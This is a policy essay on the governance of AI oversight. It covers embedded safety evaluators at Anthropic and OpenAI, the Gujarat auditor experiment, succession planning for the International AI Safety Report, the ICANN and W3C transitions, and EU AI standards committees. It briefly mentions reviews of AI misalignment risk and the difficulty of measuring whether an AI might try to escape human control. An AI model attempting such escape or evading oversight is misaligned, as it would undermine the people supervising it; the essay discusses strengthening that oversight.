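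The loss of the veto is a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms, which let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but readers of reviews like this could never know whether Anthropic had blocked a harsher one.

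METR was more critical in its next review, which covered part of a report Anthropic had published in August on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator inside a company can publicly disagree with it, although they disagreed about a warning sign, not about whether to stop work on a model.

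OpenAI's terms are narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

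Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rules for publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds proof elsewhere. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

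Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it cannot publish the results. This is the most worrying restriction because a company's strongest models often spend months in internal use. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which has the power to act on them. Transluce can also disclose which access requests OpenAI refused.

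OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it needs a maximum length. Otherwise a finding could come out after the company has replaced the model it concerns.

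### Would these agreements survive new management?

Anthropic's agreement with METR looks more durable than OpenAI's pilots, but no law requires Anthropic to continue it. A new chief executive could end METR's access with no consequence except bad publicity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but as Gyges points out, a bank can't remove its supervisors.

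Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with independent outside evaluators. Withdrawing completely would therefore be more awkward, but the accord would not necessarily stop a company from choosing a more agreeable evaluator or offering much less access.

New leaders at OpenAI could let Transluce's pilot expire. It began in early December and ends in January 2027, and its published terms do not mention early termination. The two sides plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI's commitment has already weakened under its current leaders, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access Sam Altman promised in September.

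Staff departures at the evaluator could also be disruptive. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, so Transluce needs OpenAI's consent to replace anyone who leaves. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and six people at Anthropic would be about a quarter of that number. If two or three of the six took jobs elsewhere, METR would keep its contract but could lose much of its knowledge of how Anthropic works.

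Several contract terms would help these arrangements outlast the people who negotiated them. The contract could require the company to give a year's notice before ending access and allow the evaluator to publish the reason. It could also specify the qualifications that embedded staff need, so that the evaluator can replace them without renegotiating. OpenAI's pilots already help in one way by letting Transluce take a dispute to the Foundation's safety committee, whose members do not all answer to the chief executive.

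### Pollution audits in Gujarat

After a 1996 court order, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years:

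| | Comparison group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the work | Nobody, as a matter of routine | A second team, which repeated a random sample of the measurements |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, more for auditors whose readings were closer to the second team's |

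The researchers also took their own measurements at factories in the comparison group, which were still audited under the old system. They found that 59 percent of these factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the auditors had reported only 7 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many of them had made the numbers up.

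Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully where the factory had not hired them. Differences in honesty between firms therefore can't explain the result.

Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide.

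The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. An AI overseer that copied only one of these changes might get a much smaller benefit.

### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators?

METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so it meets the Gujarat standard on payment. It doesn't meet the standard on selection, because Anthropic chose it and could choose another evaluator next year. Apollo's clients both choose and pay it, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors, though Apollo's rule against fees that depend on results removes the most obvious incentive to favor clients. In November, OpenAI chose all four of its assessors.

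AI companies could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to revenue. An outside body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, pick one at random for each assessment, and pay a fixed fee. A second team would repeat part of the work, as in the worked example of a release decision. Apollo could still earn market rates, but the companies would no longer be its clients.

The first difficulty is the shortage of evaluators. Suppose four organisations are qualified to assess a company and two have to step aside because of close ties to it. The random draw is then between the other two, and if the company may also reject one on security grounds, it has effectively chosen its evaluator. Gujarat had enough auditing firms for a random draw to be meaningful, but creating enough AI evaluators would first take money and training. Until then, the outside body could rotate assignments among the few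 that exist and decide itself whether a company's objection is valid.

AI tests are also much less settled than pollution measurements. Two competent teams sampling the same chimney should get roughly similar results if the factory is burning the same thing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

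Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would therefore be a mistake for AI evaluators. If they earned more by matching a second team, they would have a reason to use the most common method and avoid reporting an unusual danger. A second team could be more useful for checking facts, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and counted the results correctly. Where the two teams disagree about what the results mean, they should publish both views.

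A more basic difference is that Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish them for high readings. An AI developer that dislikes its randomly chosen evaluator can refuse it access, so random assignment would probably require a law. The European Commission can already demand access to general-purpose models, and could choose outside experts at random. In the United States or Britain, participation would be voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to take part.

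### A scientific report with a famous chair

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses, and how to reduce them, so that governments can work from the same evidence. It does not test models. Its authority is closely tied to its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. The British government chose him after it hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and he chaired the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

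About 100 experts contribute to the report that Bengio chairs, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel, and the British AI Security Institute supplies the secretariat. These people could probably produce another edition without him. But there appears to be no published rule on how long the chair serves or who would choose the next one, and a replacement picked hastily by one government might not have Bengio's standing with other governments.

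The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research, also had a well-known first chair, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who led it from its creation in 1988 until 1997. Member governments elect the chair and other senior leaders for each round of assessments, which usually takes five to seven years. Most people who rely on the panel's reports would struggle to name its five elected chairs.

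The IPCC's rules also worked when its chair left abruptly. Rajendra Pachauri resigned in February 2015 after a colleague accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. A vice-chair, Ismail El Gizouli, took over until governments elected Hoesung Lee that October, and work on climate assessments continued.

Elections can expose a chair to pressure from governments and companies. In 2001, the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had spoken forcefully about climate change, could be replaced as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The next year, Watson lost the chair to Rajendra Pachauri after the United States withdrew its support. An elected chair of the AI report would face similar pressure from the few governments whose countries host nearly all the leading developers.

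The United Nations chose a more formal model for its scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. One of its two co-chairs is from a developed country and the other is from a developing country.

The International AI Safety Report could borrow part of this without becoming a negotiation between governments. Its authors control the text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The advisory panel could elect a vice-chair while Bengio is still chair, stagger their terms, and leave decisions about the text to the authors. The vice-chair could then present an edition with Bengio, so that governments and scientists would know the next chair's work before relying on it.

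## How have technical standards bodies survived the loss of leading figures?

When Jon Postel died in 1998, the internet's engineers faced a harder version of the International AI Safety Report's succession problem. Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had spent decades keeping the lists of names and numbers that let the internet work as a single network. His colleagues kept the lists going without much difficulty, but it took 18 years to settle who had authority over them.

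### Postel and the root servers

Postel's registry, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), handed out blocks of addresses so that no two networks claimed the same one, and recorded who ran each top-level domain, such as .uk. Postel worked under a contract from the US Defense Department, but no law obliged engineers in other countries to accept his assignments. They did so because he had done the job fairly ever since the network was tiny.

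The list of top-level domains sits in a file called the root zone, and 13 root servers give out copies of it. In 1998 the company Network Solutions ran the main server under a federal contract, and the other 12 copied from it. That January, Postel asked the operators of those servers to copy from IANA's server instead. Tech Monitor reported at the time that he had redirected five of them, while a later Wired article puts the number at eight. Both servers held the same data, so internet users noticed nothing.

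According to one recollection in *Jon Postel's papers*, a mailing-list discussion of internet history, an operator told Network Solutions about the request, and the complaint reached Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's internet adviser. Magaziner phoned Postel and in effect told him, "Put those back or you'll never work on the Internet again", and Postel put them back.

Some people thought Postel's redirection was an attempt to seize control just as the government was about to publish its own plan for domain names. Carpenter (2025), in *Jon Postel's papers*, disagrees, and he and another participant remember it as a demonstration that moving the root was easy if the operators trusted the person who asked. Both were friends of Postel recalling events 27 years later, so their memories are not neutral evidence. Under either interpretation, several operators changed a critical part of the internet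 because one man asked them to, and a phone call from the White House was enough to reverse the change.

### ICANN starts without its founder

Postel knew that personal trust would not be enough for much longer. Soon after the redirection, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Net’s Numbers Man Surveys the Domains* that the only workable plan was one "that essentially everyone agrees to". On 2 October 1998, he sent the Commerce Department a proposal for a nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to take over the registry. InternetNews' *Postel’s Death Clouds Future of Internet Domain System* reports that the proposal soon met criticism, and that even the International Trademark Association supported it only reluctantly.

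Postel died on 16 October 1998, aged 55. He had been due to become ICANN's chief technology officer. The next day Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, wrote a tribute titled "I Remember IANA", as if Postel and the registry were the same thing. *In Memory of Jon Postel* reprints it (Cerf, 1998).

After Postel died, his colleagues could replace his expertise because several of them had done the daily work with him for years. But many engineers did not know ICANN's first directors, and none of his colleagues could vouch for them as well as he could have.

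ICANN then spent years arguing with its critics about whom it represented. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five directors, but two years later the board decided to abolish those seats. One of the five, Karl Auerbach, had to sue to see the corporation's records. The United States had planned to withdraw by 2000, but its Commerce Department still held the registry contract and approved every change to the root zone. Other governments objected, and at a United Nations summit in 2005 several of them pushed for international control.

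### What the internet community got in exchange for US oversight

The Commerce Department rarely interfered with ICANN, but its contract allowed it to give the work to someone else if ICANN behaved badly. When the department announced in March 2014 that it would hand over its oversight role, people who depended on ICANN asked who would restrain the board afterwards. They negotiated new limits on the board alongside the transfer for this reason, as Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* describes.

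The result was the Empowered Community, made up of five groups that represent regional address registries, country-code domains, generic domains such as .com, ordinary users and governments. Under the bylaws adopted in 2016, it had these powers among others:

| Power | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Approve a change to the most protected bylaws | Three groups, with no more than one objecting |
| Reject a change to the ordinary bylaws | Three groups, with no more than one objecting |
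| Reject a budget or strategic plan | Four groups, with no more than one objecting |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the groups | Three-quarters of that group |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | Three groups, with no more than one objecting |
| Remove the whole board | Four groups, with no more than one objecting |

Governments cannot vote when the other groups challenge something the board did on governments' advice. Without this exception, governments could help shield a decision they had asked for.

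Most of these powers let the community stop or replace the board, but not run ICANN itself. The engineers and the address registries also kept the right to end their own agreements with ICANN and take their parts of the registry elsewhere.

The timing of ICANN's new bylaws mattered as much as the powers they contained. In *Thank You to the Global Multistakeholder Community*, ICANN's board records that the bylaws would take effect when the US contract expired. The community could insist on them because the government would not give up its role until ICANN had agreed. People who want limits on an AI overseer's board should likewise ask for them while a founder or funder still has something to hand over.

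The transfer nearly failed in Congress. Congressional Research Service (2016) reports that lawmakers had barred the Commerce Department from giving up control during the 2016 fiscal year, and some wanted to extend the ban. Critics feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence over the internet. Supporters replied that the government had planned to privatise the system since 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Should the U.S. Relinquish Its Authority Over the Internet Domain Name System?* Four states sued, but a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the transfer. The ban and the contract both expired on 30 September 2016, and neither was renewed.

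ICANN soon faced a serious dispute over whom it served. In 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the organisation that runs the .org domain to a private equity firm for more than $1 billion. Many charities that use .org addresses protested. ICANN refused its consent in April 2020, two weeks after it was urged to do so by California's attorney general, who supervises it because it is a nonprofit based in the state. The protests and the attorney general probably both influenced the decision, so it is weak evidence that the community could have restrained ICANN without the state's help.

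### The Web Consortium becomes independent

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, had much longer to prepare for its founder's exit. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, started W3C at MIT in 1994 and was its director. The consortium was not a legal entity, so MIT and partner institutions in France, Japan and China employed its staff and signed its contracts.

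In January 2023 the consortium became a nonprofit in its own right, as W3C (2023) announced. This changed who was legally responsible for the organisation, but left most of its technical work alone:

| | Before 2023 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Hosted by four institutions | US nonprofit with public bylaws and audited accounts |
| Overall direction | The director and the hosts | A board on which W3C's members have a majority |
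| Formal objections to a standard | The director, or staff acting for him, decided | A council of the chief executive and two advisory groups decides |
| How groups write standards | By consensus, with review by members | The same |
| Patents | Anyone can use the standards without paying royalties | The same |

A revised rulebook introduced the new way of deciding objections in June 2023, and this was the real end of Berners-Lee's authority. In 2017, he had approved a standard that let browsers play copy-protected video. Opponents forced a vote of the members, who upheld his decision by 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then resigned from the consortium. The dispute resembles the one over van Rossum's last big decision on Python. But W3C's members could already overrule their founder by vote, and he stayed on for several more years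 while others took over most of his decisions.

Berners-Lee kept a permanent seat on the board, which W3C said was "to ensure that Sir Tim's vision continues". One seat cannot control a board, and his presence probably reassured members who trusted him more than a new corporation. However, the seat never expires, and his influence may go well beyond his one vote.

### How a committee passes an AI standard

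Neither of the two main committees for AI standards has a founder whose departure could threaten it in this way. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes international standards for AI. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI. A draft usually goes through these steps:

1. A national body proposes a project, and the members vote on whether to start it.
2. Experts nominated by the national bodies write a draft.
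3. The committee collects comments and revises the draft until it reaches consensus. This doesn't require unanimity, only that no important group still strongly opposes a major part of it.
4. The national bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count.

Suppose only 30 participating members vote, and the result is 22 to 8. The draft meets the two-thirds test with 73 percent support, but it still fails because the eight negative votes are 27 percent of the total, above the one-quarter limit. A company that wanted to block the draft would need to persuade eight national bodies, each of which has to agree its position with its own members first.

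The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, works in a similar way, but its drafts also go out for public comment, and larger countries' votes count for more in the final ballot. Its standards can also gain legal force. If the European Commission decides that a standard meets the requirements of the AI Act, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is then presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

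These committees can survive the loss of almost any member. If an expert leaves, a national body can nominate another, and the ballot works the same way whoever is in the chair. ISO also limits a committee chair to nine years in total and requires the chair to be neutral. Individuals still matter in the small groups that write the drafts, where losing a good editor can delay work by months. But people outside the committee do not rely on that editor's word when deciding whether to accept the standard.

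### Where Europe's AI standards stand

Standards take a long time to produce under this arrangement. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or policing, in May 2023. According to a timeline published by the Council of the EU, the standards were due by April 2025. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the high-risk rules were supposed to take effect.

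In October 2025, the technical board that supervises the committee tried to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip its final vote if the earlier ballot, held with the public consultation, is positive. The committee would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but if a consumer group found a real flaw, companies would be using the flawed version before the committee corrected it.

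The first standard, EN 18286, seems to have had a final vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one closing in June. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, about 18 months after the original deadline. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to design, document and monitor its AI systems. When CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it, standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging had yet to follow.

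Meanwhile the EU postponed the rules themselves, and the AI Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A committee that runs late can therefore help delay a law even if nobody on it intends to, and companies that dislike the law have little reason to hurry.

### Who takes part, and who pays?

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that industry dominates JTC 21. By its count, as reported by Euronews (2025), 54 of the 143 members worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Microsoft and IBM had four members each. Civil society groups made up 9 percent.

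The European Commission cites a different result, from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, because a self-employed consultant might count as industry in one survey and as independent in the other. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire.

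Python and the IETF publish enough about people's employers to enforce limits on how many can come from one company. Nobody outside JTC 21 could check whether it was obeying such a limit. The committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when using what they learned in meetings.

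The experts' time is the main expense. If following one working group takes a day a week, it would have taken roughly 150 working days, allowing for holidays, between the Commission's request in May 2023 and the first standard's legal effect in October 2026. A large company can spare an employee for that long and will benefit if the standard suits its products, but a small charity usually can't spare anyone.

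National bodies are also open about what companies gain by joining. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards agency ILNAS, offers "market players" who join the agency's national AI commission "privileged access" to the work of both committees.

The EU funds some of the groups on the other side. Its average yearly grants are about €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to an environmental coalition, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and €1.65 million to a group for small businesses. The total of about €4.2 million a year covers all the subjects on which Europe writes standards, from toys to AI.

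The money does bring some influence. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The small-business group chairs the working group on quality and risk management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to the first standard from the beginning.

### The standards bodies' reply

CEN and CENELEC say anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation and that they have publicised their work on AI more than is usual for standards. They cite a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The Commission adds that turning a law into technical requirements takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards.

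The Commission also makes the final decision on whether a standard gets legal effect, and it has shown some willingness to refuse. It found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI from SC 42, unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. Industry influence over a committee is less dangerous when a public authority can reject the committee's work. But the authority needs its own experts to do this well, and a long delay makes it harder to reject a draft and start again.

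Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, including disclosure of who employs each expert. The Commission refused. Those rules also require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason to waive the declaration, but the Commission could still require experts to disclose their employers.

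The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) had told them that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process in detail. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to go further and make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

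The Commission had already proposed wider reforms in October. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the reforms would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and standards developed under EU law would be free to read. The Commission would also clarify when it can issue "common specifications", a substitute for standards that are not ready.

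The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to the proposals. The proposals could also work against each other, since small groups need time to read drafts and consult their members, and a faster timetable favours organisations with full-time staff. Four years is also a long time in AI. Common specifications would help if a committee stalled, because companies could no longer count on a missing standard to postpone their obligations. But the officials writing them would need the technical knowledge that the Commission now relies on industry for.
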